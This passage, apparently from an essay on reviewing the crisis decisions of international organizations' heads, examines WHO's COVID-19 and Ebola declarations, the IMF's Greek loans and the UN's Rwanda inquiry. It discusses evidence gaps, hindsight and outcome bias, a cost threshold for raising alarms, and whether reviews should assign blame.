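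The panel's staff used this material to build a chronology of the pandemic's first months, which Singh, McNab and colleagues later published in *The Lancet* as *How an outbreak became a pandemic*. The chronology combines two reviews of the published literature with WHO's documents and correspondence and submissions to the panel, and experts verified it. Using several kinds of source helps in reviewing an executive head, because reviewers can use scientific articles to establish what researchers knew by a certain date and internal emails to check whether WHO knew it too. If the panel had relied on WHO's files alone, it could have missed a warning that WHO had overlooked.

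This method worked less well for governments. The panel could read WHO's email, but it depended on published sources and on what officials chose to tell it to learn what happened inside health ministries. It later recommended that WHO receive "guaranteed rights of access" to countries to investigate outbreaks, according to the Nepali news site Setopati, which also reported that some experts faulted the panel for failing to hold WHO and others accountable. Poor access may partly explain the panel's restraint towards governments, but it is a weak explanation for its restraint towards WHO, whose files were open. The panel's mandate to look for lessons probably mattered more there.

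### Missing records at the IMF

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office is a permanent part of the institution and has its own staff, but its study of the euro crisis shows that these advantages are not enough to get the evidence it needs when officials have kept poor records.

In May 2010 the IMF agreed to lend Greece €30 billion, alongside €80 billion from European governments. The IMF's rules for exceptionally large loans required a high probability that the borrower could sustain its debt, and Greece did not meet that test. The Executive Board changed the rule so that it could approve the loan without first requiring Greece's creditors to accept losses. The evaluators found that the change had bypassed the usual careful review. They also found that the growth forecasts for Greece and Portugal had been too optimistic, and that working with the European Commission and the European Central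 Bank had exposed the staff's technical judgement to political pressure.

For *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office interviewed current and former Managing Directors, Board members, senior staff and European officials, and received a large volume of internal documents, to find out how the IMF had reached its main decisions. But the office reported that officials had prepared many papers "outside the regular, established channels" and sometimes kept them in personal files. Staff searched at length for records on some sensitive matters and could not find them. The office received other sensitive papers only after the Managing Director intervened, when it had already sent a draft of the report to IMF staff for comment. The office wrote that in some instances it "has not been able to determine who made certain decisions". It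 also could not assess the relative roles of management and staff.

The office's terms of reference require it to avoid interfering with current lending programmes. Several Board members and senior officials also argued that this ruled out any evaluation of Greece while the 2012 loan was running, because that loan was inseparable from the 2010 loan it had replaced. The office, unsure how much cooperation to expect, followed the majority view and covered only the first loan. In 2002, by contrast, the Board had strongly supported evaluating a loan to Brazil that was still under way.

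Christine Lagarde, who had become Managing Director in 2011, welcomed the evaluation as an "independent and in-depth account" in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office's Report* (2016). She thought the findings showed a "qualified success", according to *IMF rebuked over role in troika and its lending to Greece, Ireland* (2016) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. She argued that the loans had given time to build financial defences and that Greece had stayed in the euro. This defence of the loans' results does not settle who decided what in 2010. The Board gave full or qualified support to all five of the evaluators' recommendations, including a renewed commitment to transparency and independent evaluation. The evaluation office and IMF staff also began work on a protocol for future evaluations.

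A protocol can speed up the handover of papers but cannot recover unrecorded conversations, so before an emergency begins, the organization has to require officials to keep a decision log and file their messages in the official system. Officials may respond by moving sensitive discussions to the telephone, but a log that the head must sign at the time of each decision would at least show who made it and what reasons they gave.

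### Confidentiality and publication

Panels offer confidentiality because it makes people more willing to talk. A junior official who thinks the Director-General waited too long is unlikely to say so if the Director-General will find out who said it. Governments and companies also share information with international organizations in confidence, and may stop if a panel publishes it. The Ebola Panel's non-disclosure agreements let it see such material quickly. However, the panel's annex does not list the internal documents its members read, so readers cannot check how well they used their access.

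The Volcker committee, by contrast, named its witnesses wherever possible and required government officials to speak on the record. It made exceptions for people who might face retaliation, including most of its Iraqi witnesses. The Independent Panel met behind closed doors but, according to its *Questions and Answers*, published documents from its meetings within days and posted submissions on its website.

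Publication matters most when outsiders already distrust the organization, as they did after H1N1. If a panel clears officials based on files it hasn't published, it faces the same suspicion they do. The Volcker committee's approach seems the better default, because the people who need protection are mostly subordinates and outside informants. An executive head has much less claim to protection, since the purpose of the review is to make the head explain a decision in public. If a document is too sensitive to publish, the organization can release it later. The IMF opens some categories of its records after three or five years and others after twenty, which lets historians check an evaluation, though often too late to affect anyone's career.

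### Reviewing during the crisis or afterwards

When the Ebola Panel reported, people in Guinea and Sierra Leone were still falling ill without any known contact with earlier patients. The panel had hoped the epidemic would be over by then. The Independent Panel worked during a pandemic and gave WHO's governing bodies progress reports in November 2020 and January 2021. It planned from the start to suggest "course corrections" where it could.

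A review during a crisis can still save lives, and witnesses' memories are fresh. But it takes time from the people running the response, who may also be reluctant to admit mistakes while they are still making similar decisions. The panel also does not know how the crisis will end, which makes it harder to say how much damage a mistake did. This matters less for judging the decision itself, because a fair judgement depends on what the head knew at the time.

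Waiting also has drawbacks. The IMF's evaluators reported six years after the first Greek loan, and they left out the second Greek loan and one to Cyprus because both were still running when the evaluation began. The IMF's own staff were also supposed to review each exceptionally large loan within a year of its end, but their review of the Portuguese loan was still unfinished after nearly two years.

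An organization can combine the two approaches if it secures the evidence early. Annan's order to preserve records took effect while Volcker's committee was still hiring, and a similar order on the first day of an emergency would take little effort. A small team could then take statements and report urgent faults during the crisis, and a full panel could judge the executive head afterwards.

### How a weak record shows in the report

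When a panel cannot establish who made a decision, it tends to blame the institution. The Ebola Panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency and wrote that "independent and courageous decision-making" by the Director-General and WHO's Secretariat had been absent in the early months. It did not separate what Chan decided from what her staff failed to tell her. The report does not make clear whether the panel lacked the evidence to do so or had the evidence but held back because it regarded its work as "a learning exercise for everyone concerned".

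Reliance on memory is easier to spot. If the account of a crucial meeting rests only on interviews held years later, without minutes or messages, the people who attended have had time to settle on a convenient version. A careful panel states the limits of its evidence. The IMF's evaluators wrote that they could not be sure they had seen every relevant document. The Volcker committee set out Boutros-Ghali's successive explanations of the bank contract and attached his letter to its report, so that readers could see how they had changed.

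## Judging a decision made under uncertainty

Luck affects how a decision turns out, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was sound or careless. Suppose an executive head raises the alarm whenever an outbreak has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a catastrophe. About nine in ten of those alarms will turn out to have been needless, although each may have been worth raising. A panel that judged by results would repeatedly fault the head for following a good policy.

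Reviewers can guard against this by working in a fixed order:

1. Rebuild what the head knew, or could easily have found out, on each date, and leave out anything that researchers learned later.
2. State the rule that applied at the time, such as the definition of an international health emergency.
3. Ask what a careful head with that information and under that rule would have done.
4. Only then look at how the crisis ended, to work out how much harm a mistake did.

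Careful heads can disagree, so more than one decision may have been acceptable. What others did at the time is useful evidence. If several health ministries acted earlier on the same information, the head could probably have done so too. If the head's own expert advisers were divided, it is hard to call either choice careless. Reviewers should also consider the options short of a full alarm, such as a blunt warning to governments or a second meeting two days later.

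### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

The outcome comes last because people find it very hard to set aside once they know it. The classic evidence is Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a health care journal later reprinted. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group saw only the passage. Four other groups also saw a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so most of these students received a false ending.

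In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who did not know how the Gurkha war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. This tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was is called hindsight bias.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that an outbreak became a pandemic may focus on the one email that predicted it and overlook the many that did not.

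Telling people to ignore the outcome helped very little. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but the likelihood they gave that outcome still rose by an average of 9.2 points. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, which is close to what a review panel does. Those who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

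Witnesses can make the same error. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had occurred. An official who tells a panel "we all knew by the middle of January" may therefore be sincerely mistaken, which is another reason to prefer a dated memo to an interview.

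Later research has left the size of the effect uncertain. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's database of replications lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. The other two attempts failed. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12.

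The students Fischhoff tested spent less than half an hour on a short text, while panel members spend months on thousands of documents, so none of these figures can be applied directly to a review. But even a modest bias matters when a panel rules on a close case, and working in the right order takes almost no extra effort.

Hindsight bias can also lead reviewers to the wrong remedy. A crisis that was a real surprise can look predictable afterward, so reviewers may recommend more alert officials when the organization needs plans that work even if nobody sees a crisis coming. Fischhoff argues that punishing people who erred in a fallible system, without improving the system, is unfair and self-defeating.

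Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 American undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to operate. The students were told to judge only the quality of the thinking, and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

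Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The true effect was probably larger, because the students saw both versions of each case, some distance apart, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

This result has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect of the ending on their judgments was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count, so a panel member's promise to disregard the death toll offers limited protection against this bias.

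Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge cannot find out directly what a decision maker knew, a bad result can be a clue, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. A panel with full access to the files has little need for such clues, but one that faces missing records, as the IMF's evaluators did, has more reason to treat a disaster as a sign that something went wrong beforehand. Even then, the disaster is weak evidence about any one person.

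Baron and Hershey also note that governments seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. Panels therefore rarely see reckless decisions that succeeded by luck, or similar-looking outbreaks that died out on their own. Requiring a review after every declared emergency, as Canada does, would partly correct this, but it would still miss cases in which the head declared no emergency and nothing happened.

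### Weighing a false alarm against a missed emergency

A simple way for reviewers to decide how much evidence should have been enough is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let C be the harm from a false alarm, L the harm from missing a real emergency, and p the probability, at the time of the decision, that the emergency is real.

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the harm from a false alarm, and L the harm from waiting when the emergency is real. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C from raising the alarm and p × L from waiting. The head should raise the alarm when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L).

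Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 49. The head should act if the chance of a real emergency is above 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. At a 5% chance, the expected harm is 2.45 units from waiting and 0.95 from acting, so the head should act even though the alarm will probably prove needless.

L must include only the harm that a timely alarm would have prevented. Much of the damage from a pandemic would happen no matter how early the Director-General raised the alarm, and including that damage in L would make almost any alarm look justified.

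The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about the costs. Affected countries lose trade and tourism after an alarm, and they may value those losses far more highly than a distant government does. Part of C is lost credibility, which nobody can measure well, though WHO had felt its effects when critics accused it of overreacting to H1N1. Part of L depends on whether governments will do anything when the alarm sounds. Modest changes in these estimates move the threshold a long way:

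| Assumption | C | L | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| A false alarm does more damage to trade and credibility | 7 | 49 | 12.5% |
| An alarm prevents much less harm | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Both | 7 | 9 | 44% |

A head who estimated a 20% chance of an emergency and waited was wrong under the first three assumptions and right under the last. The estimate could also be disputed, since no one can check the probability of a unique event.

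An alarm that governments ignore prevents little harm, but it also disrupts little trade if it proves false. Doubts about whether governments will respond therefore lower both C and L, and may leave the threshold roughly where it was.

This form of the test also assumes that the head must act now or never, but the head can usually reconsider in a week. If the extra week would settle whether the emergency is real, the relevant loss is only the harm added by that week's delay. If that is 4 of the original 49 units and C is still 1, the threshold for acting today rises from 2% to 20%. Delay is therefore easier to defend when new evidence is about to arrive, and much harder when the disease spreads so quickly that a week's delay would cause a large part of the harm.

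When costs are disputed, the test is a poor way to reach a verdict, but it is still a good way to find out what the disagreement is about. A panel can ask what costs the head assumed, then work out how much they would have to change to favor the opposite decision. If only absurd figures would justify the choice, the criticism is strong. If ordinary disagreement about trade losses could reverse the verdict, the panel should call the case close. It should also judge false alarms and missed emergencies by the same method, because a head who expects blame only for late alarms has an incentive to declare too often.

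### COVID-19 from the first signals to the alarm

News of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, reached WHO by three routes on 31 December 2019, according to the Independent Panel. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask for information after seeing media reports. An alert appeared on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks. WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin from Wuhan's health authorities that described 27 cases. In a statement defending its record against a *Lancet* commission, WHO (2022) dates the first alerts to 30 December.

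On 1 January, WHO asked China for details, and two days later Chinese officials gave it initial information on 44 cases. WHO alerted every government on 5 January. The genetic sequence of the virus became public on 11 January, and on 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a woman who had travelled from Wuhan.

By then the most important question was whether the virus passed from person to person. The panel's companion report found that WHO kept warning of the possibility while reporting a lack of definitive evidence. On 19 January, WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific announced evidence of limited transmission between people. Chinese experts confirmed the transmission on national television the next day and added that health workers were among the infected. WHO's first mission to Wuhan took place on 20 and 21 January.

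Director-General Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January. Its members were split on whether to recommend declaring an international health emergency, and they met again the next day, when China locked down Wuhan. WHO knew of nine cases outside China, none of them fatal. Tedros did not make the declaration. He told the public that there was an emergency in China that might yet become a global one.

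He then travelled to China for talks with senior officials on 27 and 28 January. By 30 January, 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases but still no deaths. The committee met again that day and recommended a declaration, and Tedros made it. On 11 March, with 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries, WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic.

This reconstruction excludes some well-known findings about the early outbreak because they came later and cannot count against a decision made on 23 January 2020. Two later studies linked only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the Wuhan market first suspected as the source, which suggests that people were already infecting one another in December. Retrospective work has also shown that the virus had spread much further by late January than anyone had recorded.

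Even the case and death counts for the day the lockdown began differ between reports. The panel's main report gives 830 cases and 25 deaths, and the companion report gives 581 and 17. The two may use different cut-off times, but a reviewer has to establish which figures the committee could have seen.

### The decision not to declare on 23 January

The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international health emergency by the time the committee first met on 22 January. It cited the four conditions that governments use to assess an event: serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, significant risk of international spread, and significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A new virus that had infected health workers and reached several countries seems to satisfy at least three.

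The panel's reasoning has a gap, however. Under the Regulations, a government must notify WHO of a possible emergency if an event meets any two of the four conditions. When deciding whether to declare an emergency, the Director-General instead applies the definition of an international health emergency. The outbreak arguably met that definition too, but terms such as "extraordinary" leave more room for judgement than a checklist does.

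WHO defends the decision by pointing to the nine cases abroad and to the committee's advice that, in WHO's summary, the event was not yet an international health emergency. The Independent Panel describes the same committee as split. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a divided committee can still advise against a declaration. Tedros would have needed strong reasons to overrule experts who had clearly said no. With the experts divided, the choice depended much more on his own judgement, and the Regulations gave him the final say.

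The small number of foreign cases is also a weaker defence than it seems, because countries were mainly testing people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, and so would have missed most local transmission. WHO had published its first testing protocol only on 13 January. A careful leader could have known both facts at the time and treated the nine foreign cases as a minimum.

However, Tedros kept the question open, went to China to gather information and called the committee back within a week. Since experts with the same evidence disagreed, a careful head might have made the same decision. A supporter of the cost test could reply that a split committee implies a probability of catastrophe far higher than 2%, so Tedros should have raised the alarm. But the committee's task was to say whether the event met a legal definition, not to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The reply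 also depends on how much harm a week's delay could be expected to do.

WHO is more open to criticism over what it told governments earlier in January. The Independent Panel argued that, with a new respiratory pathogen, health authorities should assume that it spreads between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. This applies the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. WHO instead followed its usual practice of basing its advice on the balance of existing evidence.

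WHO replies that it did urge precautions. Its alert of 5 January advised governments to take measures against transmission between people, and its guidance of 10 January covered protection against airborne infection in health care settings. The panel acknowledged that WHO had mentioned the possibility of transmission and had told health workers how to protect themselves, but objected that WHO had never told governments to plan as if transmission was happening.

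This criticism relies much less on hindsight. Doctors already knew that related viruses, including the one that caused SARS, spread between people. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers, so some authorities thought the early signals justified precautions. A plain instruction to assume transmission would have done far less harm than a formal declaration if it had proved wrong, so WHO needed much less evidence to give it. WHO could have issued it without the Emergency Committee.

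### The rules or the people applying them

The Independent Panel put much of the blame for the slow start on the Regulations themselves. It called them "a conservative instrument" that constrains rapid action, because they require step-by-step verification and confidentiality while a respiratory virus spreads within hours. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the Panel's description of the alert system as "too slow" and "too meek". An article in The Conversation similarly argued that the 2005 Regulations set requirements a Director-General must meet before acting.

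The COVID-19 Review Committee took a different view in WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021), which Tedros sent to the World Health Assembly shortly before the Independent Panel published its own report. According to WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), an article by a federation of public health associations, the committee shifted attention from the design of the Regulations to governments' failure to implement them. On this view, better rules would have achieved little if governments had neglected them too.

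The Independent Panel's explanation is somewhat convincing for the first three weeks of January. WHO had to request verification from China and wait for replies, and its staff did not reach Wuhan until 20 January. It is much less convincing for the decision on 23 January. If the outbreak had already met the criteria, as the panel believed, the Regulations allowed Tedros to declare an emergency that day. He held back because of how he and his advisers judged the evidence.

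The Review Committee's emphasis on implementation fits the following weeks better, when governments had been warned and most did little. Neither explanation shows whether Tedros judged well on 23 January, and the Independent Panel said it did not intend to assign blame.

### Whether eight days made a difference

Tedros declared the emergency eight days after the committee first met. The committee said on 30 January that countries could still interrupt the spread if they put strong measures in place to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and promote social distancing. Only a minority of countries then began a comprehensive response, which is the main reason to doubt that the delay did much harm. In Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*, the Independent Panel's co-chair Helen Clark says that many countries took "minimal action" even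 after WHO's highest alert. Those governments might have done no more if the declaration had come eight days earlier.

Sudhvir Singh, who advised the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response and led the analysis of its chronology, says by contrast in the panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021) that losing even a few hours or days can have deadly consequences. He was speaking of the whole chain of events from the first cases onwards, but his general point is hard to dispute because an early epidemic grows so quickly. Known cases outside China rose almost elevenfold between the committee's two meetings. The minority of governments that responded to the declaration could have used the extra week.

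The delay probably did some harm in the countries that were ready to listen and little in the rest. Most governments' inaction therefore probably limited the harm, but that does not mean the decision was right. On 23 January Tedros had no way of knowing that most governments would ignore him a week later, and a head who expects the alarm to work has to treat a week's delay as seriously harmful.

The Independent Panel used its harshest language about the period after the declaration, calling February 2020 a "lost month" in which governments could and should have curtailed the epidemic. Most did not, the Panel said, because they failed to appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than strong measures with uncertain benefits. In terms of the cost test, they clearly saw the harm of acting needlessly but underestimated the harm of acting late.

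Hindsight could have influenced this finding as well. In its companion report, the panel warns against claiming that the right choice at each stage was "obvious", because that ignores the "radical uncertainty" of a new disease. Yet it writes in the main report that it is "glaringly obvious" that February was a lost month. The panel also studied the responses of 28 countries, chosen to represent the best, worst and median death rates, and concluded that those that acted early did much better. Its staff knew the death rates when they assessed the policies, so they may have been quicker to see foresight in countries with low death rates.

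Still, judged by what was known at the time, the criticism of governments is stronger than the criticism of the declaration date. By 30 January governments had WHO's emergency declaration, the example of Wuhan and a list of recommended measures. On 4 February Tedros told them that China had 20,471 confirmed cases and 425 deaths, and WHO published a response plan the same day. Governments did not need to know how the pandemic would develop to start testing more widely and buying protective equipment.

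WHO's own part in the lost month is harder to judge. Many governments acted only after it used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, although the word had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time and WHO had declared a formal emergency almost six weeks earlier. Tedros could have noticed during February that governments were not responding to the official term and tried blunter language sooner. But on 4 February the countries outside China had reported only 176 cases in total, and calling that a pandemic would have invited the same charge of exaggeration that WHO had faced over H1N1.

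## Deciding who was responsible and what happens to them

After reviewers find that an alarm came too late, they must still decide who was responsible. The Ebola Panel criticized WHO's timing more harshly than the other WHO reviews did, but said much less about the one official who could have acted sooner.

### What the Ebola Panel found

Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. WHO called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference in April, but Chan did not convene the Emergency Committee until August. She declared an international health emergency on August 8. By then, governments in West Africa had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths.

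The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that experienced staff at headquarters and in the regional office for Africa, some after working in the field, had warned early that the crisis was serious. Médecins Sans Frontières had also warned WHO. According to the panel, either the staff's warnings did not reach WHO's senior leaders or the leaders did not see their significance. The panel suspected that WHO had hoped to manage the crisis through "good diplomacy" instead of a larger emergency response.

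It matters a great deal which of these happened. If managers held the warnings back, Chan's fault was to run an organization in which bad news travelled slowly. If she read them and waited anyway, the fault was in her own judgement. The panel left the question open and listed five groups of causes for the delay:

- **Conditions in the affected countries.** Health systems and surveillance were weak, the virus had reached cities, families hid cases, and unsafe burials continued. Few people realized early on how much the population moved around.
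- **Politics in those countries and elsewhere.** Some national authorities at first denied that they had cases, or how many, and they feared the economic cost of openness. In certain other countries people tried to exploit the situation for political gain.
- **Dilemmas inside WHO.** Officials worried about challenging governments and about damage to trade. Critics had attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1. Data were also scarce, because organizations used conflicting definitions of a case and were unwilling to share what they had.
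- **WHO's organizational culture.** WHO was used to technical work and setting standards, and had little experience of large emergencies in several countries at once or of confronting its member states.
- **The international community.** Governments ignored warnings, partly because earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small. WHO had no level of alert between an ordinary outbreak and a full emergency, and some politicians and media spread irresponsible messages.

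The panel did not rank these causes. Most of them explain why the outbreak was hard to understand or control. Only the third group gives reasons a well-informed Director-General might have waited, and the panel did not say which officials had those worries or whether Chan shared them.

The panel's findings do not name any WHO official. Its discussion of the Regulations begins with the Director-General's personal duty. Declaring an emergency can bring her into conflict with governments, so she and the Secretariat need courage and independence, and the panel found both missing in the early months. A few pages later, the report notes that she did not declare the emergency until August, then refers to "a range of factors" and turns to WHO's lack of a culture of rapid decision-making. The panel recommended strengthening "all levels of WHO" so that it could declare emergencies, although the Regulations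 give that power to the Director-General alone. It listed the ability to "make sound decisions quickly" as a requirement for the head of a new emergency centre.

This wording affected how people understood the report. CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws* (2015) said that the process for declaring an emergency under the Regulations had caused the unjustifiable delays. The panel had attributed the delays to WHO but listed them among the shortcomings of the Regulations and their application, so this was a natural reading.

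In March 2015, shortly before the panel first met, the Associated Press published internal emails showing that senior WHO officials had discussed in early June 2014 whether to declare an emergency, and that some staff feared the affected governments would see a declaration as a hostile act. The panel mentioned leaked documents as one of the things that had weakened WHO's communications, but did not use them to explain who had argued for waiting.

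#### The committee that Chan did not convene

The panel had complained that the Regulations allowed only a "binary decision", to declare an emergency or not, and it wanted an intermediate alert. The law professor David Fidler objected in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015), pointing out that the Director-General could already convene the Emergency Committee without declaring an emergency, and that a meeting is itself a public sign of serious concern. Chan had convened such a committee nine times over MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, and had never declared an emergency over it. Six of those meetings were before August 2014, including two in May and June of that year, while Ebola was spreading.

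Chan therefore knew about this option and was using it for another disease during the same weeks. Fidler argued that the panel focused so much on the declaration that it never explained why she did not convene the committee on Ebola. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone might have resented a meeting almost as much as a declaration, which would fit the panel's remarks about fear of challenging governments. But the panel had open access to WHO's files, and it could have asked Chan for her reason and published her answer.

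### Whether a review should assign blame

The Ebola Panel and the Independent Panel on COVID-19 both set out to find lessons rather than assign blame. The main reason for this approach is that officials admit mistakes more readily when they do not fear for their careers.

Failures of this size also have many causes. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, WHO's regional office for Africa had fewer than ten people in its core team for outbreaks and emergencies, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel. WHO's member states approved the budget, and if they had dismissed Chan, her successor would have inherited the same small team. WHO was also dealing with MERS, polio and two strains of bird flu.

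Defenders of no-blame reviews often cite air accident investigations. Under international civil aviation rules, investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The system works well, and pilots and engineers report many of their own errors. However, aviation also has licensing authorities, employers and courts that can deal separately with a reckless pilot. WHO has no equivalent for a Director-General who makes a bad decision in good faith, so if a review panel declines to judge that decision, probably nobody will.

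Without a finding about the head, member states have little to act on. They can fund a new emergency centre, but if a review blames the organization's culture, they have no one to hold to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying difficulty as the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that each can blame the others and nobody answers for it. This makes it hard to assign responsibility for a budget or a vaccination campaign, but less so for an emergency declaration, because the treaty names the person who decides.

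The argument for shielding people from punishment so that they speak candidly is also weaker for the head, who has less claim to protection than the staff. Reviewers could promise staff that the panel will not seek to punish honest mistakes, without promising the Director-General the same. They could also state who was responsible without recommending a penalty, and leave governments to decide what to do. A useful finding might be that the Director-General received a certain memo in June, had the power to convene the committee, did not convene it, and gave reasons that the panel considers inadequate.

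This approach may lead a head who expects a personal verdict to delay a decision until the staff have written enough memos to share the blame. Reviewers would therefore have to treat needless requests for more advice as a decision to wait.

### The Carlsson inquiry

The inquiry into the UN's conduct in Rwanda shows that a report can discuss shared causes and still identify who did what. Extremists killed about 800,000 people in Rwanda between April and July 1994, most of them from the Tutsi minority, while a small UN peacekeeping force was in the country. On 11 January its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had cabled New York about an informant who described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsi. He intended to seize the weapons.

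Kofi Annan ran the UN's peacekeeping department at the time. The reply went out in his name, signed by his deputy, Iqbal Riza. The department told Dallaire that the operation exceeded his mandate and that he should take the information to Rwanda's president and three Western ambassadors.

Carlsson and his colleagues traced the cable through the UN and recorded who saw it, who answered it and who never heard of it. They found that officials had made serious mistakes, chiefly by failing to follow up the warning forcefully and to inform the Security Council. They also criticized Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali, the leaders of the mission in Rwanda and the Council itself, which voted two weeks after the killing began to cut the force to about 270 people. Their main conclusion was that member states had given the mission too few resources and too little political support, but they still examined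 the part each office had played.

Annan had ordered the inquiry as Secretary-General, knowing it would examine his own former department. When the report appeared in December 1999, he accepted its conclusions, including those about UN officials, and acknowledged that he had been one of them. He expressed deep remorse for the UN's failure. The inquiry did not recommend disciplinary action, and neither Annan nor Riza, by then his chief of staff, lost his job. In June 2001 member states gave Annan a second term.

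By Bovens's definition, Annan had given an account and a forum had judged it, but he faced no formal consequence. He was still accountable to some extent, because the governments that reappointed him had been able to read the findings for eighteen months, and any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed him. They considered much besides Rwanda when they chose to keep him. Readers of the Ebola Panel's report had much less information for making such a choice.

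### What happened to the officials

None of the executive heads whose conduct these reviews covered lost their post because of the findings. Several lower-ranking officials did lose theirs, though not always because of a review.

| Official | Subject of the review and date of its report | What happened to the official | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutros Boutros-Ghali, UN Secretary-General | Rwanda, December 1999 | The United States vetoed his second term, November 1996 | Before the report |
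| Kofi Annan, UN Secretary-General | Rwanda, December 1999 | Won a second term, June 2001 | After |
| Margaret Chan, WHO Director-General | H1N1, May 2011 | Won a second term, May 2012 | After |
| Margaret Chan | Ebola, July 2015 | Finished her second term, June 2017 | After |
| Dominique Strauss-Kahn, IMF Managing Director | Euro crisis, July 2016 | Resigned over criminal charges that prosecutors later dropped, May 2011 | Before |
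| Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO Director-General | COVID-19, May 2021 | Won a second term, May 2022 | After |
| Babacar Gaye, head of the UN mission in the Central African Republic | Response to sexual abuse by soldiers, December 2015 | Resigned at the Secretary-General's request, August 2015 | Before |
| Johnson Mogoa Kimani Ondieki, UN force commander in South Sudan | Violence in Juba, November 2016 | The Secretary-General ordered his replacement | Same day |
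| Four WHO workers | Sexual abuse during the Ebola response in Congo, September 2021 | WHO announced the end of their contracts | Same day |

Boutros-Ghali and Strauss-Kahn left office for reasons unrelated to the reviews, which came out three and five years later. Chan was already in her second and final term when the Ebola Panel reported, so governments could have punished her only by dismissing her with less than two years left.

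Tedros is a better test because he still needed votes. Global Health Platform's *WHO DG Election* notes that he ran unopposed in 2022. Governments had four months after the Independent Panel's report to nominate a rival. They may have approved of his record, but they may also have thought a sitting Director-General impossible to beat.

WHO's history gives some support to the second explanation. In *Selecting WHO Director-General* (2026), Mukesh Kapila, a former UN official, argues that every Director-General who wanted a second term got one, despite shortcomings that were evident in the first. He writes that international agencies tend to prefer a flawed leader they know to one they don't. The sample is small, since WHO has had only eight heads in 78 years and not all of them sought another term, but it suggests that the prospect of re-election puts little pressure on a Director-General to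 answer for a crisis.

#### Officials lower down

In August 2015, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked Babacar Gaye, the Senegalese general who led the UN mission in the Central African Republic, to resign after a new accusation that UN peacekeepers had raped a girl. A panel under Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court, was already studying how the UN had handled earlier reports that French and other foreign soldiers outside UN command had abused children. In December, after Gaye had left, the panel found that he had abused his authority by failing to act on those reports, a finding that gave further grounds for his departure.

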